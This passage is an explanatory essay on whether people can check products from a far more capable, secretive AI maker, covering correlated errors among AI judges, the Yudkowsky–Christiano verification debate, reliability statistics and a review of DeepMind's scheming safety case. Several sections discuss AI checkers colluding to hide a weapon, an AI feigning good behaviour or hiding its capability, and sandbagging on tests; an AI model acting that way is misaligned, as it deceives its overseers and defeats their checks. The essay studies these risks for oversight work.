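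Ruter could isolate the bus's critical functions without settling whether Yutong was trustworthy. The bus's systems were only loosely connected, and Ruter could block the single route between those functions and the outside world. It began setting up firewalls and a way to delay signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached the bus. Experts had also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them. Ruter tightened its requirements for future purchases and asked the national authorities for rules covering all operators. It wanted to act before the arrival of the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more integrated and harder to isolate.

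Ruter's experience is good evidence that a customer can limit a complicated product without understanding all of it. But its engineers had to know buses well enough to recognise a SIM card and trace what it connected to, which they could not have done with a sealed product. A firewall also does nothing about instructions already in the software, and somebody still has to judge whether each delayed update is safe.

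### Independent programs that fail together

Several checkers can catch faults that a single checker would miss. If three inspectors each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. Engineers have used the same reasoning to make software reliable. Separate teams write programs for the same task, and the engineers run all the programs at once and use the answer that most of them give.

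John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this reasoning in 1984 and published their full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more and compared every answer with that of a trusted program.

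Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 126 times expected if their failures had been unrelated. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures were not confined to one university. The students had found the same parts of the problem hard. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

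In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together 429 times in a million, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and with several of the five coding tools, though no program written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

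Voting still helped, but it removes only one checker's peculiar mistakes and leaves those that most checkers share. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that went with the majority failed 131 times. But one bad program caused over half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The worst 5 per cent of groups did barely better than the worst 5 per cent of single programs, with at least 419 failures each compared with at least 429.

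A department worried about safety might let any one checker veto a product. The Airbus A310 used a similar rule for its wing flaps. Two different programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. A veto rule catches more faults but rejects more good products. If ten independent checkers each wrongly vetoed 5 per cent of good products, the department would reject 40 per cent of them.

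Testing also cannot practically show that checkers are independent enough for the most dangerous products. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Shared failures would be rarer still, so nobody could run enough tests to count them.

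### How many opinions ten AI checkers are worth

Developers already use language models to check other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges (five small models, each with two styles of instruction) which of two answers was better, and compared their choices with trusted ones. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The standard formula for *n* judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), implies that these ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

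Three leading models from rival companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company did.

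Other researchers have found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more errors, though so do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem because people rely on AI checkers most when they can no longer spot the mistakes themselves.

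Looking inside the models does not seem to solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models' judgements of whether claims were true, using both their answers and probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. Pairs of probes wrongly agreed that a false claim was true 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for pairs of answers, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as the errors in the answers.

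More varied checkers do help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from about 1.9. But the three leading models alone were right slightly more often than the mixed group of eleven, 93.3 per cent of the time against 91.5. Independence cannot make up for checkers too weak to recognise a fault, and most human and AI checkers might be too weak to recognise one in the guardian's work.

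### Whether AI checkers would collude

So far the checkers have made honest mistakes. Very capable AI checkers might also agree to deceive people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such systems would be extremely dangerous, thinks they probably would.

Suppose one AI designs a machine and a second AI with different goals checks it, and neither cares about people. If the checker reports a hidden weapon, people stay in control and neither AI gets what it wants. If the checker keeps quiet, the two can divide what they gain. This is worthwhile for both AIs, even though their goals differ, as long as each prefers a share to nothing. That is true unless one AI's gain is exactly the other's loss.

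The checker would need a reason to expect its share. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions the two usual suggestions. The AIs might read each other's code to confirm that each will keep its promise, or each might predict the other's decision without communicating. Yudkowsky adds that the designer could build the checker's share into the machine, in a form that only a very capable checker would recognise. People could not join such a bargain, because they could not tell whether an AI's promise to them was sincere.

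Rewarding AIs for informing on each other may not help for long. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people who rely on such rewards to a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The children can use their treasure to pay anyone who reports a plot, but only until the sociopaths are able to seize it.

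Eric Drexler gives the most detailed reply, which he first published in 2019 and repeats in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion depends on circumstances that people control. It is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, interact repeatedly and know their situation. People can instead use many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, and restrict what passes between them. They can give each AI a single job with no memory of earlier ones, so that it has no history from which to learn which others to trust. They can also make one honest report enough to expose a plot, so that a conspiracy has to include every AI.

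Reading code may also be less reliable than the argument assumes. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that an AI may be unsure whether another is deceiving it about the code it runs. Inspectors of Huawei's products likewise had difficulty linking the source code they read to the equipment in British networks.

Yudkowsky answers that people should not expect to design a situation in which much cleverer systems cannot find a way to cooperate. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a way always exists. Drexler's conditions make collusion harder for any given level of ability, and his case is much better for a large, varied group than for one designer and one checker. The measurements of shared error weaken his case somewhat. If each of ten checkers had a 20 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that all ten kept quiet would be about 11 per cent if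 they decided independently, but 80 per cent if they all reasoned alike.

People would also have to know whether to believe an informer. A checker rewarded for every report might invent faults that nobody could assess. The department could ask for a demonstration instead, in which the checker would name a trigger and the staff would supply it to a box in an isolated room and see what happened. The staff wouldn't need to understand the design, although the test would miss a function that the checker could describe but not set off.

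Finding the checkers is the greater difficulty for the guardian. They would have to examine the secret design, perhaps inside a sealed computer that let out only a verdict and a trigger to try. They would also have to be nearly as capable as the guardian. Checkers built by the guardian would not be independent, but a rival laboratory that built them would have a system that could probably rediscover the dangerous knowledge, weakening the reason for keeping it secret.

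### Buying what you cannot judge

Customers often buy from sellers who know more than they do. Economists use the term credence goods for things like car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer cannot judge this, sometimes even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families.

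An experiment with 936 students tested the usual remedies. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, with equal probability, and did not know which. The seller set prices for both and, if the buyer agreed to trade, found out which one the buyer needed. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. An adequate treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and an inadequate one nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

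Some groups played with no safeguards. Others had one or more of four. Under "liability", sellers had to supply an adequate treatment. Under "verifiability", buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for the expensive one after supplying the cheap one. Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and competition that they could choose among four sellers. With each safeguard on its own, Dulleck and colleagues found:

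| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Not possible |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |

Only liability worked well. Economic theory had predicted that verifiability would work equally well, because sellers would set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment and so would have no reason to cheat. Sellers hardly ever set such prices. Reputation and competition led more people to trade but did not noticeably improve the treatments. Even with no safeguards, about a quarter of sellers supplied the right treatment every time.

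None of the four applies easily to a seller that nobody can punish or replace. Competition needs another seller, and there is only one guardian. A bad reputation hurts a seller when customers can find out that it cheated them and go elsewhere. The students could tell from their points after every round whether they had been cheated, whereas the department might learn nothing about a hidden function for decades. Verifiability would remain possible, because inspectors can sometimes confirm what a seller delivered, as they did with the microchips. But the students gained almost nothing from knowing exactly what they had received when they did not know whether it was what they needed.

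Ordinary liability would also fail, because a court can fine a company or imprison its directors but has no obvious way to punish a guardian that people cannot switch off. In the experiment, the rules gave sellers no way to supply an inadequate treatment, so liability worked regardless of what sellers wanted or whether anyone could punish them. The nearest equivalent for the air cleaner is a limit that people build and control themselves, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Such an enclosure can prevent only some kinds of harm, however, whereas the students' rules could guarantee a treatment that worked.

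Buyers also keep the power to refuse. With no safeguards, buyers in the experiment earned an average of 1.0 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have had by not trading. They kept trading partly because half of them needed only the cheap treatment in any round, and so could not discover that the seller would have cheated them. A city whose ordinary ventilation still works can refuse the guardian's boxes with little harm, but refusing during an epidemic that ordinary ventilation could not control might lead to many deaths.

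## The view that people cannot check what a far more capable maker gives them

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI were far more capable than people, no check they made beforehand could show that its most important work was safe. Someone who cannot judge a car repair can ask another mechanic, but he thinks people would have nobody to ask about such an AI's work. He made this case in 2022, in a long list of arguments that advanced AI would kill everyone. Within weeks Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that checking work is nearly always much easier than doing it. If Yudkowsky is right, the health department's trials and inspections could never justify switching on the guardian's boxes.

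### Yudkowsky's argument

The output Yudkowsky has in mind is a plan for what he calls a pivotal act, a single very large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. People might be able to check a more modest plan, but he thinks it would make no difference, because another developer would build the dangerous system soon afterwards.

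An AI that could plan such an act would be better than people at whatever the plan involved. It would consider options that never occur to them, so they could not retrace its search. They also only partly understand the world in which the plan would take effect, so they could not tell what would happen by reading it. The AI would have discovered something about the world that people did not know, since otherwise they could have made the plan themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plans in some field, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. People could not foresee all the effects of plans made even by a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

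An AI that understood its situation could also choose what people saw. It could behave well to win their trust, or hide how capable it was.

The argument has four premises:

1. A decisive output achieves something that people cannot achieve by themselves.
2. The AI can produce it only by using facts that people do not know.
3. People would need those facts to foresee everything the output will do.
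4. The AI may want to deceive people and can choose what it shows them, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the output is safe.

The conclusion is that people cannot establish, before they use a decisive output, that it is safe.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim, since some things are beyond people only because they are hard to find. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John Cook (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. An AI might find them by a method unknown to any human, and anyone who can multiply could still check the answer. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which specialists soon checked and simplified, is a real example.

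For the guardian, though, the second premise is true by design, because its products depend on knowledge that it keeps from people.

### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise by imagining that somebody shows people in the thirteenth century a complete and correct design for an air conditioner. A pump compresses a gas, which heats it. The gas flows through an outdoor coil, where it loses heat and becomes a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the low pressure makes it evaporate and take heat from the room. A good metalworker of the time could have followed every pipe on the drawing, but nobody could have worked out from it that cold air would come out, because nobody knew how a liquid's boiling point depends on pressure.

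Yudkowsky calls this "magic", meaning that someone can see a whole strategy and still not understand why it works. He expects the most magic where human understanding is poorest. He worries most about the human mind, because optical illusions and hypnosis show that it can be influenced in ways few people would predict. He allows that even a superintelligence might not beat a person at noughts and crosses, because there is nothing left to discover in the game. By the same reasoning, the guardian would have little room for magic in a ten-line program that controls a fan, but a great deal in anything that acts on the lungs.

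The example is about predicting what a machine will do from its design. If the metalworker had built and powered the air conditioner, anyone in the room would have felt the cold air within minutes. They would not have discovered all its other effects, just as engineers who knew exactly how refrigerators worked were slow to discover that the coolant damaged the ozone layer.

### Christiano's reply

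In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's view, including that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately take control away from humanity. But he considers the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the risk convincingly, none of which would have to be decisive. If so, people would not need the kind of output that the first premise describes.

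When a reader asked for examples, Christiano began with his own field, theoretical computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In physics, confirming that general relativity explains the observations is far easier than inventing the theory, and checking that results from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim is easier than designing and building the collider. People who could never make a graphics chip or a quantum computer can still find out whether one is good if they can run experiments on it. He was a little less sure about judging a chip from its design and manufacturing process. He thought checking was also easier than inventing in philosophy and other fields with less objective evidence, especially if the author has to supply a convincing justification.

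In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check that it works. He thinks such tasks are becoming more important because reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, now works well in general. This may also be a reason for concern, because if developers can reward only what they can check, their systems will improve fastest at that, and training will do much less to improve everything else.

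Several of Christiano's examples depend on access that the guardian would refuse. He says software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmers did and why, and have them write good tests. He says reading the paper is usually not enough to check a machine learning result, and someone has to repeat the experiment or inspect the code. His example that best applies to the air cleaner is the chip that people judge by running experiments on it.

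### Knowing what to ask

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, replied that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to. For example, people who are not hackers cannot tell which hackers are good. Another participant answered that non-hackers can at least see whether a particular hack works. Wentworth said that a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and change it later, and that a customer who doesn't know this matters won't ask about it. He added that examples of the problem are hard to find because it mostly occurs where people struggle to see what matters.

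Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), applies this to ordinary shopping. He looks at his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and water bottle, and expects that thorough research into almost any of them would reveal a fault he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. His desk, for instance, used to give him a sore neck because he was adjusting to an awkwardly placed screen without realising it, and the pain came much later.

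He and Christiano had earlier argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never notice how much of the cooling is wasted.

Critics replied that chairs and desks support the opposite view, because sitting in a chair to check whether it is comfortable is much easier than making one. Christiano claimed that checking is easier than making, which can be true even when checking is hard. A person who buys slightly faulty furniture is still much better off than one who has to build everything at home. Some readers also thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One noted that Christiano had withdrawn from public debate after joining the US government, so his published views may be out of date.

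Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to cause trouble if it is hard to check and people's survival depends on it. This seems right to me and is compatible with what Christiano said. Checking the air cleaner could be a thousand times easier than inventing it, and the department could still be unable to do it.

### A maker that is trying to deceive

Several participants objected that most of Christiano's examples involve honest work, and that one cannot generalise from these to the work of someone who is trying to hide a flaw. Wentworth's desk is also an example of honest work, since nobody designed it to hurt his neck. One participant mentioned the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood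 found a mistake. Kempe's mistake was honest, and a deliberately hidden flaw might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Christiano answered that people who try their hardest to make hardware that others will think is useful will usually end up making useful hardware. He thinks making hardware that only seems useful is possible but much harder. If someone else then argues that the hardware is useless, recognising that the argument is correct is also much easier than making the fake was.

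His first point is a good reason to think that the air cleaner would do what the guardian claimed, because a box that did nothing would have to pass the classroom trial, and supplying a working one might well be easier. But a working air cleaner could also have a hidden function, just as a chip with a hardware trojan passes its tests because it is a good chip in every other respect. The difficulty of faking a good air cleaner would not protect anybody from a hidden function in a real one.

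The second point is more useful against hidden functions, and Kempe's proof is some evidence for it. Mathematicians overlooked the mistake for eleven years, but they could see it once Heawood showed them a map on which Kempe's method failed. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike relies on the same difference in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program written by an AI, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real.

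In the discussion of Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about how far this view holds. Christiano had looked at the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that ordinary people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He asked for examples where they could not. Wentworth thought that the lack of examples proved little, because people would have trouble recognising such a case even if shown one. He compared this to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even after hearing each lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case. Christiano replied that people can study cases where the truth comes out anyway, such as when someone who claims that a program is insecure proves it by breaking in.

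Christiano's argument is the stronger one for software. A contest between human programmers is weaker evidence about the guardian, whose trick might depend on biology that nobody else knows. A second AI could still support its claim without explaining the trick, by naming a trigger for the department to try, but only if it could find one and did not collude with the guardian.

### What P and NP can settle

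Both sides appeal to an unsolved question in computer science, which is whether P and NP are the same. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The 3-SAT puzzle belongs to NP because a computer can quickly check whether a setting of the switches meets every condition. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" to some questions that it cannot quickly answer.

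Wentworth objects that computer scientists define NP to contain only questions whose evidence is easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports a difference between making and checking only among problems where checking is already easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim". He also gives a task where making is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

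Christiano replied that a customer doesn't need a method that works for every program. A customer who asks for a program that stops and gets one he can't follow can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the first is too close to six inches to measure easily. This is a good answer when the maker can supply something plainer. The guardian might not be able to, because a plainer air cleaner could reveal the secret.

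Another participant argued that checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker could always ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem from scratch. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the checker can do whatever the solver can, and the health department can't.

Large prime numbers illustrate the effect of secrecy. Suppose somebody hands over a 2,000-digit number and claims that it is the product of exactly two primes. The maker can easily produce such a number by multiplying two primes. If the maker also supplies the primes, anybody with a computer can check the claim almost at once. Without them, the only known general way to check it is to factor the number. The guardian is like a maker that keeps the primes secret. A zero-knowledge proof could let people verify the claim about the number without seeing the primes, because that claim is exact.

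Most practical questions are not precisely defined. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, which he could not write down as a computing problem. A critic pointed out that complexity theory does not apply to such a question, since P and NP classify only precisely stated problems. So Wentworth is right that the theory is little help in deciding whether to trust a product, but it does not support his view either.

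### Doing one thing and doing nothing else

The theory does help to separate two kinds of claim. One is that the air cleaner has a harmful function, meaning that it does something harmful in at least one circumstance, such as on a certain date or when it receives a radio signal. Anyone who knows of such a circumstance can name it, and the department can test it. The other is that the air cleaner has no harmful function, which no single trial can show because it must hold in every circumstance.

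Computer scientists call precisely stated claims of the second kind co-NP, and most believe that some true ones have no short proof. A participant in the 2022 discussion thought that "this plan contains no hidden message" was closer to this kind. Interactive proofs like those Shamir studied can sometimes help a weak checker even with these claims, but only if somebody has defined *H* exactly, which for the air cleaner would mean listing every kind of harm.

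Christiano's strongest examples are about whether something does one stated thing, such as whether a chip calculates correctly or a theory fits the observations. Users of Wei's website can likewise check that their photographs appear when they post them, but they can't confirm by using the site that it isn't also copying their private messages. The hardest cases for Christiano are about whether something also does anything else. Wentworth says that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure, which means verifying that no input will let an attacker in. Yudkowsky wants people to know all the consequences of a plan before anyone carries it out.

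Separating the two claims removes much of the disagreement. Christiano says that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Yudkowsky can accept that people can feel cold air. Some disagreement remains about stated functions, because a customer may state the wrong one, such as asking for a cold breeze when they want a cool house.

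Christiano's remaining hope is that AI helpers will find the flaws and people will confirm them. After he had left the discussion, one participant asked how this process would end. People can keep asking a helper for problems and having the maker fix them, but when the helper finds no more, they still have to decide whether to believe that none are left.

Christiano had argued earlier that people don't need to catch everything. Wentworth had said that reviewing scientific papers is easy only because reviewers may miss some of the problems, and that almost nobody would feel competent to do it if missing one meant death. Christiano replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful probability of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI.

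Whether a small chance of being caught deters a maker from cheating depends on how often it has to cheat. Suppose an employee files a false expense claim every month, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being noticed. The chance that at least one is noticed within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, which would deter many people. A guardian that hid one function in one design would face the 10 per cent risk only once. If that function could kill most of a city, people could not learn from the mistake and check more carefully next time. Yudkowsky's whole list depends on this point, that people must succeed at the first attempt that could kill them.

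His standard is still very demanding. Nobody can foresee every effect of even an ordinary product made by an honest human. Manufacturers sold hydrogenated vegetable oil for decades before researchers established that it contributed to heart disease. People accept this risk because they usually notice the harm in time to withdraw the product. They could accept some of the guardian's products too if something they understood limited the damage.

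If people sent back everything else, they might have nothing decisive left, as Yudkowsky expects. Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure in *On AGI Ruin*, his item-by-item reply to the list. He thinks there may be easier pivotal acts that nobody has made public, and points out that many failed searches are weak evidence when the searchers share blind spots. In mathematics, people have already received and checked important results that they could not find themselves. A sealed air cleaner is a much less promising case, because the department could confirm that it prevents infections but would have to take the guardian's word that it does nothing else.

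## How much a record of clean tests can show

The department can get evidence beyond the guardian's word. Each person who uses a box and stays well makes it slightly more likely that the box is harmless, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose the box gives every user the same chance *p* of some harm, and what happens to one user has no effect on the others. One user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* users escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely it is that everybody escapes. Statisticians usually look for the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and treat anything higher as implausible:

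(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the highest plausible risk is about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths. The article applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. A series of about 25 patients would give a limit of 12 in 100.

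If 3,000 people use the air cleaner and none is harmed, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 8 million people would be harmed among 8 billion users. The true risk may also be zero, and the department cannot tell from the trial which figure is closer to the truth.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is much looser for any group with few members in the trial. If 60 of the 3,000 users have severe asthma, the limit for people with that condition is 1 in 20. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule for harms that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

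A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a trial report to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the department's nurses record only coughs and fevers, 3,000 clean records provide no evidence about kidney damage.

### Harms that look like ordinary illness

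The rule assumes that nobody would suffer the harm without the product, which is not true of most illnesses. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in which the researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients for liver problems. If they had found no cases, they could have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they also followed a similar number of patients who had not taken it.

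A comparison group solves the problem in principle, but it needs to be very large. Suppose one child in 100 is hospitalized with breathing trouble each year, and the air cleaner raises this to 1.1 in 100, an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as before. If 3,000 children had working air cleaners and 3,000 had dummy ones, the department would expect 33 cases in the first group and 30 in the second, but chance would typically shift the difference by about eight. To have a four in five chance of noticing the increase, it would need roughly 160,000 children in each group. If the same extra risk were of a disease nobody had seen before, 3,000 users would probably be enough to reveal it.

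### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers have to show that some failures are far rarer than 1 in 1,000. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the requirement would have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

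By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand air cleaners running day and night accumulate about 88 million hours a year, so the department would need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft computers that are allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One such computer would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

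Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The worst faults tend to be found first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini mention large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

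Testers can sometimes run a system faster than it runs in use. If a system acts once a day in use but a tester can run it ten times a second, the tester could cover a billion hours' worth of decisions in about seven weeks. The department might test a fan controller this way, but not the effect of the air on children's lungs, because a trial cannot speed up children's growth.

Bridge engineers have another shortcut. If a bridge holds twice the heaviest load it will ever carry, it will almost certainly hold a normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software rarely allows this kind of reasoning, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some stress gets too high. Running the air cleaner in a hot, dusty room would be a good test of an ordinary fan, but nobody outside the guardian would know whether it was a good test of whatever else is in the box.

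Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run without failure for a time *t*₀. They calculate that this person should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running without failure for a further time *t*. After one clean year, the chance of another is one in two, and the chance of ten more is one in 11. People who know a lot about similar products can reasonably be more optimistic, but then most of their confidence comes from that knowledge and little from the test.

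A maker's past success gives only limited assurance about its next product. If one starts with no opinion about the maker, and all *n* of its products have met the standard, the chance that the next will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good products from the guardian, the eleventh would still have a one in 12 chance of falling short. This calculation assumes that the eleventh product resembles the other ten, but a vaccine and an air cleaner may have nothing in common except their maker. Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

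These limits have held for more than thirty years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests but accepts that demonstrating ultra-high reliability with them is very difficult. Some products are this reliable, and engineers know it because very large numbers of copies have been in use for years. A million air cleaners would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, but people in a million rooms would have been relying on them before that evidence existed.

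Whether 10⁻⁹ is low enough depends on what a failure does. With a billion boxes in use, about one would fail every hour. That would be a nuisance if each failure only stopped a fan, but if a failing box released a germ that could spread, even one failure would be unacceptable.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

The same argument now appears in a dispute about AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and know enough about its own situation, and Gemini had done poorly on tests of both.

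Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on this document for three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise it as unusually clear but think it relies far too heavily on tests. They argue that the makers of a system that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹. No known method can demonstrate this for a conventional safety-critical system with black-box tests alone, and they see no reason why an opaque AI system should be easier.

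The comparison with aircraft is loose, because Google DeepMind was claiming that the model lacked an ability, not estimating a failure rate. A few tests can be good evidence that an ability is missing. For example, someone who cannot follow three simple sentences of Finnish probably does not speak it. But this inference requires that the sentences be a fair sample of the language and that the person be trying to understand them.

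Barrett and colleagues doubt that the tests met these conditions. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count the 11 as about three distinct tests. The model might also have done badly on purpose, and the safety case offered no evidence against this. They conclude that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the specific behaviours tested, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the document when it decided to deploy the model or had published it only as research.

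They write that engineers in other industries support such claims with evidence that includes formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design and checks on how the maker works. The guardian's secrecy rules out most of this evidence, so the department would depend on tests even more than Google DeepMind did.

### Harms that appear late or in somebody else

From 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Trials in the 1950s showed that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in the daughters of women who had taken it while pregnant. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, about one in 1,000 of these daughters developed the cancer,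 about 40 times the usual rate. Between 5 and 10 million Americans took the drug or were exposed to it before birth.

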